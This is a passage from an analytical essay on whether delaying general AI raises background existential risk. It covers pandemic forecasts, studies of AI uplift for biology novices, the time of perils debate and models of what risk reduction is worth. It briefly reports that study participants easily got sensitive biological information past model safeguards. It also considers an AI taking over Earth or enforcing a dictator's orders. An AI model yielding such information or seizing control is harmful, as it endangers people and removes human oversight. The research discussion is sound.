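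The forecast rate also falls after 2050 because the forecasts for 2100 include futures in which AI has transformed the world or humanity has already died out for other reasons. Clancy assumes that engineered pandemics could not happen in these futures, so he removes them. From other answers in the tournament, he puts their combined probability by 2100 at 30.1 percent for the experts and 3.65 percent for the superforecasters. The correction raises the experts' rate after 2050 from 0.05 to 0.13 percent a year. The corrected rate between 2030 and 2050 is about 0.41 percent a year, so the hazard falls by a factor of three instead of seven. The superforecasters' rates barely change. The corrected figures are the better guide to a world that postpones general AI, though Clancy had to combine the biosecurity experts' pandemic forecasts with other specialists' views on AI.

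Clancy needed these rates for an economic model of whether faster science is worth its dangers, so he replaced the gradual rise with a single jump. On the experts' figures, the hazard rises from 0.18 percent a year to between 0.53 and 0.58 percent around 2037, and on the superforecasters' figures it doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 percent around 2038. Clancy chose these dates, which nobody in the tournament had forecast, and a jump at almost any time in the 2030s would fit nearly as well.

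The two groups differed far more about the worst outcomes. The median superforecaster gave a 0.85 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 10 percent of humanity by 2100, while the median expert gave 4 percent. For extinction, the medians were 0.01 percent and 1 percent. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe is more than three times the experts' extinction figure and over 300 times the superforecasters', although his category also includes a collapse without recovery. Replacing his estimate with the superforecasters' extinction figure lowers his total for all risks except AI from 9 to 5.6 percent.

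### How good the forecasters have been

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's participants on the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen. Group medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

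Accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about existential risk, so the results give no reason to prefer the experts' 1 percent to the superforecasters' 0.01 percent. None of the pandemic forecasts in the table has reached its deadline.

The participants greatly underestimated progress in AI. On four questions about AI performance, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought only 2.3 percent likely by then. If AI makes biological attacks easier, the participants may have placed the rise in risk too late in their 2022 forecasts. The size of that error would depend on how much AI helps attackers.

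### Does AI make people more capable?

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

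Most participants did not expect AI to do so well until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the risk was five times as high as they had thought, but that reading is probably wrong. After AI had passed the test, the institute surveyed a partly different set of specialists and superforecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3 percent. People seem to react less to such a result than they predict they will, perhaps because once it arrives they start to doubt that the test measures what matters.

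The survey also fits poorly with the tournament, where experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing 80 million people at 0.18 percent a year up to 2030. If the chance of any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths is only 0.3 percent, more than half of such epidemics would have to be several times worse than COVID-19. Different experts took part in the two exercises, but the two figures are very unlikely to both be right.

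Experiments can show more directly whether AI gives people new abilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biological problems they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

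These results concern knowledge and analysis. Participants did not have to handle cells or repeat procedures that had failed for no obvious reason. The study was also small, with ten participants doing the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 doing the programming tasks.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble the construction of a virus. They received no instructions or training beyond safety and the use of AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2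 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes, the trial could not detect a moderate effect. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Other measures favored the AI group. Its members got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

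The contrast between the two experiments suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in mid-2025, even though AI had largely removed the obstacle of knowledge. The laboratory trial shows no sign of the ten-point rise in success that Righetti's scenario assumes (he is also one of the trial's senior authors), although his threshold refers to a different virus and a three-month test. The trial does not measure what newer models can do, or how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training, who are a small part of N but may be the most dangerous. Since the participants had no harmful intentions, neither experiment measures how likely someone is to attempt an attack.

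The trial's outcome surprised most specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it. The median forecast was a 12 percent success rate without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were the closest, at 8 and 16 percent. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Nearly half of those who answered again did not change their estimate.

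They also said their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. A fivefold higher success rate would thus little more than double the estimated risk, as one would expect if skill is only one of several obstacles. They expected 7 percent to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030, but their profession has repeatedly underestimated AI.

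AI companies have been more cautious than the trial's main result would suggest. Anthropic's own tests on novices contributed to its decision to apply a stricter safety standard to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. That same year, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats (quoted in Righetti). Such caution is reasonable when a mistake could be very harmful, but these decisions do not measure risk. Earlier similar tests often had only eight to ten participants, as Zhang and colleagues note, and the threshold for adding safeguards can be far below the level at which attacks become likely.

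The number of people able to engineer a pandemic is therefore probably growing, partly because of AI. The evidence that the risk has already risen much is far weaker. It is mostly opinion, and the best experiment on laboratory skills found that AI had a small effect at most.

### If general AI is postponed

A delay of general AI would not keep N constant. The models that gave novices a fourfold advantage in Zhang and colleagues' study already exist, and they fall well short of general AI. Clancy doubts that anyone can prevent access to openly available models that lack strong safeguards. Specialized tools are also improving. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of the field in spring 2026, describes steady progress in AI for protein design and coding agents that make computational biology accessible to more people. It also reports the first serious bipartisan US bill to require screening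 of DNA orders, which would affect the success rate.

Still, general AI could raise the number of capable people much faster. By definition it could do nearly all the intellectual work of an expert biologist, and without safeguards it could do that work for anyone. At Righetti's lower rate of 0.15 percent a year, the chance of a lone attacker causing at least one epidemic over ten years is 1.5 percent. At the higher rate of 1.05 percent a year, it is 10 percent. If only general AI would lead to the higher rate, a ten-year delay avoids most of that risk while it lasts. If existing models and narrow tools would lead to it anyway, the ten-year risk is 10 percent with or without the delay.

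Safeguards could reduce the risk from AI. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be 1.25 percent. Even with that AI capability, they put the risk at 0.4 percent if companies kept their models proprietary and resistant to manipulation and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A government could take these measures whether or not it delayed general AI.

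Clancy's corrected rates for 2030 to 2050 imply a ten-year risk of a pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity of about 4 percent using the experts' forecasts and 0.6 percent using the superforecasters'. For the reason given earlier, a decade's delay could add at most this much risk under each set of forecasts.

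## The time of perils hypothesis

We cannot predict what will happen over the coming centuries from recent trends in nuclear and pandemic risk. The influential "time of perils" hypothesis holds that humanity is in a short and unusually dangerous period, and that if it survives, it will be much safer afterward. How much we would lose by delaying general AI depends on whether this hypothesis is true and on what would end the dangerous period.

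### Parfit, Sagan and Ord

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". The name comes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a course of events that might be common to many planets. Intelligent beings discover science and soon have the means to destroy themselves. Some civilizations then limit what people may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit called the present the hinge of history and humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period".

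William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that we do not live at the time when people have the most influence over the future. But a period could be extremely dangerous without being especially influential, for instance if the people living then could do little about the danger.

Ord calls the period the Precipice and dates its beginning to the first atomic test, in July 1945. He attributes the danger to "not so much an excess of technology as a lack of wisdom". He expects the period to last a few centuries at most, because at the level of risk he estimates, humanity must either reduce the danger or succumb to it. This argument limits how long the period can last, but it gives no reason to expect that humanity will reduce the danger rather than succumb.

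### What the hypothesis requires

The philosopher David Thorstad, the hypothesis's most persistent critic, describes a strong version of it in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). In this version, existential risk is very high now, for example 10 to 20 percent per century. Within a few centuries it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

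His earlier paper *High risk, low reward* puts this into a simple model. The risk is r per century for N centuries and a much lower r′ in every century after that. The chance of reaching the safe period is then

P = (1 − r)^N.

The high value of r makes the present perilous. This period has to end soon because humanity's chance of surviving it shrinks with every century it lasts. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries, an 11 percent chance of surviving ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

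The risk has to fall very far because even a modest risk is fatal in the long run. If it fell only to 1 percent per century, humanity could expect to last about another 10,000 years. If it fell from 20 percent by a factor of 10,000, humanity could expect to last about five million years. The risk also has to stay low because even rare returns to high risk would undo the gain. If one century in every hundred were as dangerous as the present one, humanity could expect to last about 45,000 years, even if the other ninety-nine carried no risk.

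Thorstad needs such strict conditions because he is asking whether preventing extinction has astronomical value. Deciding how long to postpone general AI requires much weaker conditions. If the hazard fell by nine tenths over the next fifty years and rose again in the year 3000, the strong version of the hypothesis would be false, but the fall would still matter a great deal to that decision.

Thorstad and Richard Yetter-Chappell also disagree about how probable the strong version has to be. Thorstad called it "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and *High risk, low reward* describes the arguments for it as inconclusive. Yetter-Chappell replied that even a 1 percent chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous. Thorstad answered that we should not automatically assign such a specific combination of claims a probability of 1 percent,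 or even 1 in 100,000, since the total probability must be divided among countless incompatible claims about the far future. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever.

Yetter-Chappell finds the carols far less credible than the time of perils, and he is surely right, since people can at least describe ways in which existential risk might fall. But his point about expected value has little bearing on whether to delay general AI, because a 1 percent chance that the hazard will soon vanish barely changes the expected exposure over the next decade.

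### Three rival histories

The time of perils is one of several possible histories of existential risk. Others are that the risk has always been low, that it has long been high, or that it rose in the twentieth century and will stay elevated.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues showed that humanity's survival so far almost rules out the possibility that extinction risk has long been high. If the risk had been 20 percent per century, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a 1 in 10^194 chance of surviving its 2,000 centuries of existence.

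The view that the risk is low even now is harder to dismiss. The superforecasters' 2022 estimates for near-extinction from nuclear war and extinction from an engineered pathogen add up to about 1 in 93,000 a year, close to the milder test's upper limit of 1 in 87,000 for natural extinction. Someone who accepts these forecasts and leaves AI aside has little reason to think the present is unusually dangerous. Ord's estimates for all risks except AI imply a yearly risk more than 80 times the superforecasters', although they cover more sources and include catastrophes short of extinction. The 81 years since 1945 are too short a period to show which estimates are more accurate.

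A permanent rise in risk fits the historical record exactly as well as a time of perils does. Under both hypotheses, the risk was low for 200,000 years and then rose, and they differ only in whether it later falls. A permanent rise is simpler because it involves one change instead of two. But both hypotheses include the most surprising claim, that the risk has jumped so far above its historical level. Someone who already accepts that jump shouldn't find a later fall unbelievable merely because it would be another large change.

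One argument for the time of perils hypothesis relies on evidence we do not have, namely that humanity survives the next thousand years. Suppose we consider two scenarios equally likely: a risk of 20 percent per century forever, or a risk of 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent per century thereafter. A historian alive a thousand years from now would have that evidence, and should give the second scenario a probability of 86 percent because people are much more likely to survive that long if the risk falls.

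Risk might also keep rising and falling, as nuclear risk seems to have done since 1945. Over many centuries, this pattern would be little better than a permanently high risk, because most of the total risk would come from the bad periods.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to expect new dangers to keep arriving. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are ones with mixed effects, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

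In his main example, the physics of the 1930s turns out differently and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need material that is very hard to make, which nobody knew in advance. Engineered pathogens may be the closest real case.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use a destructive technology. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a comparably severe economic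 collapse, so it includes global catastrophes from which humanity could recover. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

If each major invention has a 1 percent chance of being a black ball, the chance of having drawn one passes 50 percent after 69 inventions. There may be only so many technologies to discover, in which case the danger could end without any change in politics. Otherwise it continues until humanity can prevent people from using a black ball. The vulnerable world hypothesis is therefore compatible with a time of perils, but the period could last a long time without far more effective policing and global governance.

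### Settling space

Sagan thought that a civilization must settle other worlds to survive, partly as protection against catastrophes nobody can foresee. His argument has three premises:

1. A disaster that destroys humanity on one planet would usually spare people on others.
2. People can build settlements that survive without help from Earth.
3. They will build enough of them before a catastrophe strikes.

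If all three are true, extinction will soon require several separate disasters. Suppose ten settlements each have a 20 percent chance of perishing in a given century. If the disasters are independent, the chance that all ten perish is about 1 in 10 million. But if there is also a 2 percent chance of a single disaster that destroys every settlement, the risk of extinction is about 2 percent, and adding more settlements would not lower it further.

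Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that the gravest dangers could reach every space settlement. Settling other planets would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. People who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars, and a few colonists could hardly stop an AI that had taken over the Earth. Settlements in other star systems might have years of warning, but humanity will not build them for many millennia. Ord agrees that space settlement would not be enough, since an unaligned AI that affected one planet would probably affect them all.

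Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) defends the argument. Distance makes war slow and gives communities less to fight over. A hostile program sent by radio can work only if someone receives it. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, for religious or moral reasons or to protect humanity from extinction. Rendall expects some of them to cut off communications, and the species would survive even if only a minority succeeded.

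Readers of Rendall's post objected that an AI could send a killer probe more easily than people can send colonists. Space settlements would also be far more fragile than Earth and might depend on it for supplies. Rendall thinks few attackers would have a motive to hunt down a distant colony and the defenders would probably have the advantage. His case is plausible for a distant future with many scattered settlements, but it gives no reason to expect the risk to fall soon. A settlement that could outlive Earth is very unlikely within the next few decades, so space settlement should have little influence on whether to delay general AI for that long.

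### Wisdom and coordination

Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. They assume that the danger comes from power growing faster than wisdom, that wisdom can catch up within a few centuries, and that a wiser humanity would make the risk very low and keep it low. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that can acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individuals change very little.

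Thorstad finds this short on detail and tests it by considering particular virtues. A country with 5 percent of the world's population already has reason to protect those people. A world government would have reason to protect 20 times as many, but he doubts that this could reduce the risk by the factor of thousands that the strong hypothesis requires. As for patience, voters might reject a government that cared much more about future generations than they do.

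The calculation about unity seems to leave out the main benefit, which is that unity would remove some causes of catastrophe. It measures only how much more a government would gain by preventing one. A united world would have no rival great powers, so war between them would be impossible rather than a twentieth as likely, though terrorism and civil war could still happen. The end of the Cold War showed that better relations can reduce a risk quickly, but the improvement may not last.

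Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on existential risk, thinks technology could make it last. In a 2022 comment that the reference page *Duration of the time of perils* quotes, he expects the world to keep changing until it settles into some stable condition. A small model makes the idea clearer. Let e be the chance per century of extinction and s the chance per century of reaching permanent safety. The chance that safety comes first is then

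s / (s + e).

If s and e are both 10 percent, humanity has an even chance of eventual safety. If s is 2 percent and e stays at 10 percent, the chance is 1 in 6. Shulman has put the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50 percent, which in this model means s is larger than e. The model assumes that safety never breaks down once humanity has reached it, and the history of nuclear diplomacy is a reason to doubt that.

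### Protective technology

Technology could also end the dangers it has created. For this to happen, defenses must be possible against every major danger, people must deploy them in time, and the defenses must not create equally serious dangers. Shulman gives one example in a comment, that cheap local production would shorten supply chains and let industry regrow after a disaster. Economists have modeled a related argument that richer societies will pay for more protection.

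Thorstad uses asteroid defense to show that protective technology can be dangerous. Stockpiling food would help people survive an impact, but full safety requires the ability to deflect large asteroids. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it, so Ord and others consider deflection research unwise.

The objection is unusually strong for asteroids, because the natural risk is so small that even a slight chance of misuse outweighs it. It is weaker for pandemics, because the danger is far greater and defenses such as screening DNA orders or filtering indoor air give an attacker almost no help. But some vaccine research involves dangerous pathogens, so the objection still applies to some biological defenses. Bostrom's urn raises a more basic problem, since there may be no adequate defense against a future invention.

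### Aligned general AI

Many who expect the dangerous period to end think that general AI will end it. Thorstad sets this argument aside in *High risk, low reward*, and the online version of his 2022 paper also criticizes only arguments that do not appeal to AI. His objections to the other arguments are therefore not evidence against this one.

David Bernard examines it in a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organization. Five of the premises he lists concern the claim that general AI would bring lasting safety:

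1. An aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
2. It can stop any misaligned AI that someone builds later.
3. It remains aligned indefinitely.
4. Nobody with harmful aims ever gains control of it.
5. No unknown danger defeats it.

Bernard assigns no probabilities to these premises and acknowledges that some may be unnecessary. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 3 percent.

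He has doubts about several of them. Even a very capable AI might be unable to prevent war between great powers, and its arrival could speed up an arms race. Preventing anyone from building a weapon might require more surveillance than people would accept. Developers might also have to make an AI less capable to keep it aligned, which might leave it too weak to reduce these risks.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall replies to Thorstad that superintelligent AI may be a danger humanity faces only once. If humanity survives its arrival and a benign system gains a permanent advantage over all competitors, that system might neutralize the other risks for good. Rendall thinks there is a 5 or 10 percent chance that something, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, he said it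 was his subjective judgment. Shulman is more confident and imagines AI police enforcing treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

An AI could affect how much harm a delay would do without satisfying all five premises. One that detected new pathogens reliably for fifty years would lower the background risk even if it eventually failed. But if this argument is the right one, the end of the dangerous period depends on the technology that a delay would postpone.

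General AI could also create a permanent danger. A system able to enforce an arms treaty for a billion years could enforce a dictator's orders for as long. Bernard points out that an AI that does exactly what its developers intend may still cause great harm if their intentions are bad. Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so an AI could cause one in the course of eliminating the risk of extinction. Bostrom acknowledges a similar danger in his own remedies, since worldwide surveillance and an effective global government could entrench a tyranny even without general AI.

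The stability that would keep risk low therefore makes it crucial who controls the system at the start and whether anyone can correct it later. A delay would reduce this danger if people used the time to settle those questions, but it could increase it if a less accountable government took the lead in the meantime.

### What each history implies for a delay

If existential risk is as low as the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics suggest, ten more years of exposure to both would add a risk of about 0.01 percent at most. If it is higher, how much risk a delay adds depends on what would reduce existential risk. The table shows the risk a delay adds compared with introducing general AI at once, assuming a background risk that starts at 0.1 percent a year. It excludes the risk from general AI itself.

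| Course of the background risk | Added by a 10-year delay | Added by a 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| It stays high with or without general AI | 0 | 0 |
| It ends at a fixed date, whatever happens with AI | 0 | 0 |
| Only general AI ends it | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| General AI would end it at once; other defenses cut it by 1% a year | 0.95% | 3.9% |
| General AI would end it at once; other defenses cut it by 10% a year | 0.65% | 1.0% |

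If risk stays high permanently, which is the bleakest of these histories, a delay adds no exposure because the world would face the same hazard either way. If only general AI can end the danger, and it would certainly succeed, each year of delay adds a year of exposure. If it had only the 33 percent chance of success from the example above, and failure left the hazard unchanged, the expected added risk from a ten-year delay would be about 0.3 percent.

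How quickly other defenses improve makes little difference to the risk added by a short delay. For a ten-year delay, the added risk is 0.65 percent if they improve quickly and 1 percent if they do not improve at all. For a fifty-year delay, it is 1 percent if they improve quickly and nearly 5 percent if they do not improve at all.

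## What follows if the risk stays high

If existential risk stays high permanently, humanity has less to lose in a catastrophe, because a species that faces grave danger every century probably has a short future anyway. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is very high therefore have less reason to think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, unless they also expect the risk to fall soon.

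His starting point is an unpublished model by Toby Ord, which Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, set out and extended. (Sittler also publishes as Tom Adamczewski.)

### What a safer century is worth

Suppose each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and that a century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

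V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth as much as four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and as much as 999 such centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

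fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20 percent risk raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. Halving a 2 percent risk raises that chance by 1 percentage point, and survival is worth fifty centuries. The gain in both cases is worth half a century. When the risk is higher, halving it improves the chance of survival more, but the future that humanity can expect after surviving is shorter. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

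The same reduction in percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent per century and 0.5v when it is 2 percent. Fractions may be the fairer measure, since the last few points are probably the hardest to remove. Sittler quotes Ord's conclusion that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes", meaning a short future and a small achievable reduction. An extra half-century of civilization would still be very valuable, but Ord thinks the benefit is roughly proportional to the difficulty. Halving the risk might require people to give up some new technologies or accept much more surveillance.

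### If the risk later falls

The cancellation depends on later centuries being as dangerous as this one. If this century's risk is r₁ and the risk in every later century is r, survival is still worth v/r, but the reduction raises the chance of survival by fr₁. The gain becomes

fv × r₁/r.

If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in each later century, the ratio of the two is 2,000, so the gain is 2,000fv. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth as much as 200 centuries.

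A longer dangerous period makes the gain smaller. Let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and r′ after that. *High risk, low reward* derives the gain as

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r′)/r′.

The first term is the value gained during the dangerous period and never exceeds fv. The second is the added chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. At r′ = 0.01 percent, that safe future is worth 9,999v. If this is the only dangerous century, the gain is

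0.2fv + 0.2 × 9,999fv = 2,000fv.

If there are ten, we need 0.8^10 = 0.107 and 0.8^9 = 0.134, and the gain is

0.893fv + 0.2 × 0.134 × 9,999fv ≈ 269fv.

The table applies the formula to other cases, all with a risk of 20 percent per century during the dangerous period.

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20fv | 200fv | 2,000fv |
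| 2 | 16fv | 160fv | 1,600fv |
| 5 | 9fv | 83fv | 820fv |
| 10 | 4fv | 28fv | 269fv |
| 20 | 1.3fv | 4fv | 30fv |
| 50 | 1.0fv | 1.0fv | 1.0fv |

Thorstad compares living through a long dangerous period to facing a 20 percent chance of dying every day for a year. Someone who faced those odds only for a weekend would do almost anything to survive, but if the danger lasted a year, they would do better to enjoy the time left.

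One can object that people who give high estimates usually mean this century only. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 covers the next hundred years, and he expects the danger to pass if humanity survives it. In the version with r₁ and r, a higher estimate for this century alone makes reducing the risk more valuable. Thorstad answers that these people attribute today's danger to powerful new technology, and that future technology will be even more powerful, so they need to explain why the risk should fall.

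He is right about that, but the objection limits what we can conclude from the model. A high estimate for this century lowers the value of safety work only if it also raises our estimates for later centuries. The risk also doesn't have to fall very far to make a difference. A drop from 20 percent to 2 percent after this century would multiply the gain from safety work by ten, though the gain would still be far from astronomical.

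### Rising value and lasting reductions

Future centuries may be worth more than this one, with more people living better lives. Thorstad again holds the risk constant, but lets the value of the i-th century grow in proportion to i, i² or i³. Cubic growth might describe a civilization that expands into space in all directions.

| Value of the i-th century | Gain from cutting this century's risk by f | 10% cut when r = 20% | 10% cut when r = 0.2% |
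|---|---|---|---|
| v | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| iv | fv/r | 0.5v | 50v |
| i²v | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| i³v | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

Growth raises every figure except the baseline, but far more when the risk is low. Faster growth puts more of the value in the distant future, and a species with a 20 percent risk per century will almost certainly not survive that long.

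Exponential growth can overturn this result. If value grows by more than 25 percent per century, it outpaces a 20 percent risk and the expected value of the future becomes infinite. That is only about 0.2 percent a year, and Sittler notes that world population more than tripled in the last century. Thorstad replies that no such growth can last forever. At 2.1 percent a year, income per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and people's wellbeing does not rise in proportion to their income. Temporary growth has a limited effect. If every century after this one were worth ten times as much, the gain under a constant 20 percent risk would be only 8.2fv.

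Safety measures might also last longer than a century. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries adds Nv if the old risk then returns. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth

[f/(1 − f)] × v/r.

When the risk is 20 percent, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.56v, halving it 5v, and cutting it by nine tenths 45v. These values are modest, given that nobody knows how to reduce the risk permanently.

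Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends the model to 20 combinations of risk and value and measures time in years, which makes it easier to study short-lived measures. In one example, the risk is about 0.22 percent a year for a century and 0.01 percent a year afterward, and the world ends after 10,000 years in any case. Halving the risk for five years is then worth about 29 times as much as the present year, and by the same method, halving it for the whole century is worth about 600 times as much. A law that lapses after one election therefore achieves only a small part of what a durable institution could.

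### Cumulative risk and background risk

Calculations that find enormous value in small reductions of risk often depend on an unstated assumption that the risk will be low for a very long time. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, takes an example from Nick Bostrom. If Earth could support 10^16 future lives over a billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^8 lives.

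Bostrom's figure refers to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, so the reduction is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the average risk must be below about 1.8 in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 percent. One generation can do little about risks a million years away, and a few careless generations could undo the work of the others. To keep the average at one in a million, humanity could go through a century with a 10 percent risk only once in 100,000 centuries.

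A second error is to ignore background risk, meaning the other dangers humanity faces. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of a $250 billion program that lowers the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent of its former level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. At their highest estimate of the biological risk, 2 percent per century, the program costs about 13 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad adds the other dangers. If total existential risk is 20 percent per century, something else will probably wipe out humanity long before the million years are over, so the cost rises to $50 per year of life, or to $250 if the program works for only one century. He estimates that the best global health programs cost about $100 per year of life.

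There may also be fewer future people than the available space could support. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. This projection deserves little confidence because it covers many centuries of human behavior, but the assumption that humanity will fill every habitable place also deserves little confidence.

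### A small chance of a very long future

These results assume that we know the later risk, and nobody does. If there is a 99 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent per century and a 1 percent chance that it falls to 0.01 percent after this century, the expected gain is

0.99 × fv + 0.01 × 2,000fv = 21fv.

Nearly all of this comes from the unlikely case. A one-in-a-million chance of such a fall would add only 0.002fv if every century were worth the same. But if value instead grew with the square of time throughout the safe period, the fall would be worth about 4 × 10^11 fv, and a one-in-a-million chance of it 400,000fv. So whether a tiny probability dominates the calculation depends on how much value the long future holds as well as how long it lasts.

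Thorstad accepts that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can be enough to give reducing risk astronomical value, but he argues that the discount is still large. A probability of 1 in 100,000 for the hypothesis divides the value of reducing risk by 100,000, and doubts about ethics, or about whether the future will be good, may reduce it further.

More broadly, Matthew Rendall criticizes the use of a constant rate. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent, the average of 0.005 percent and 37 percent. If we averaged the rates first and used 0.055 percent a year, the chance would be only 0.4 percent. Uncertainty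 about the rate makes a long future much more likely than it would be at the average rate, because in most of the histories where humanity survives, the rate was low all along.

Rendall also points out that some feared dangers may not exist. If superintelligent AI is impossible, for example, humanity doesn't face that risk anew every century. And most catastrophes would leave survivors, so our actions could still affect people in the distant future. This last point is a good reply to the claim that a high risk of catastrophe makes the long term unimportant, but it does not show that preventing extinction has astronomical value.

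Rethink Priorities proves that the value of the future is finite in all its scenarios if the risk never approaches zero. A comment on that work, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, observes that the average over different possible rates can still be infinite. Suppose we know only that the risk lies between 0 and 20 percent per century and treat every value as equally likely. Each rate above zero gives the future a finite expected length, but the average of those lengths is infinite. This result depends entirely on how much probability we give to rates near zero, and we have almost no evidence about that.

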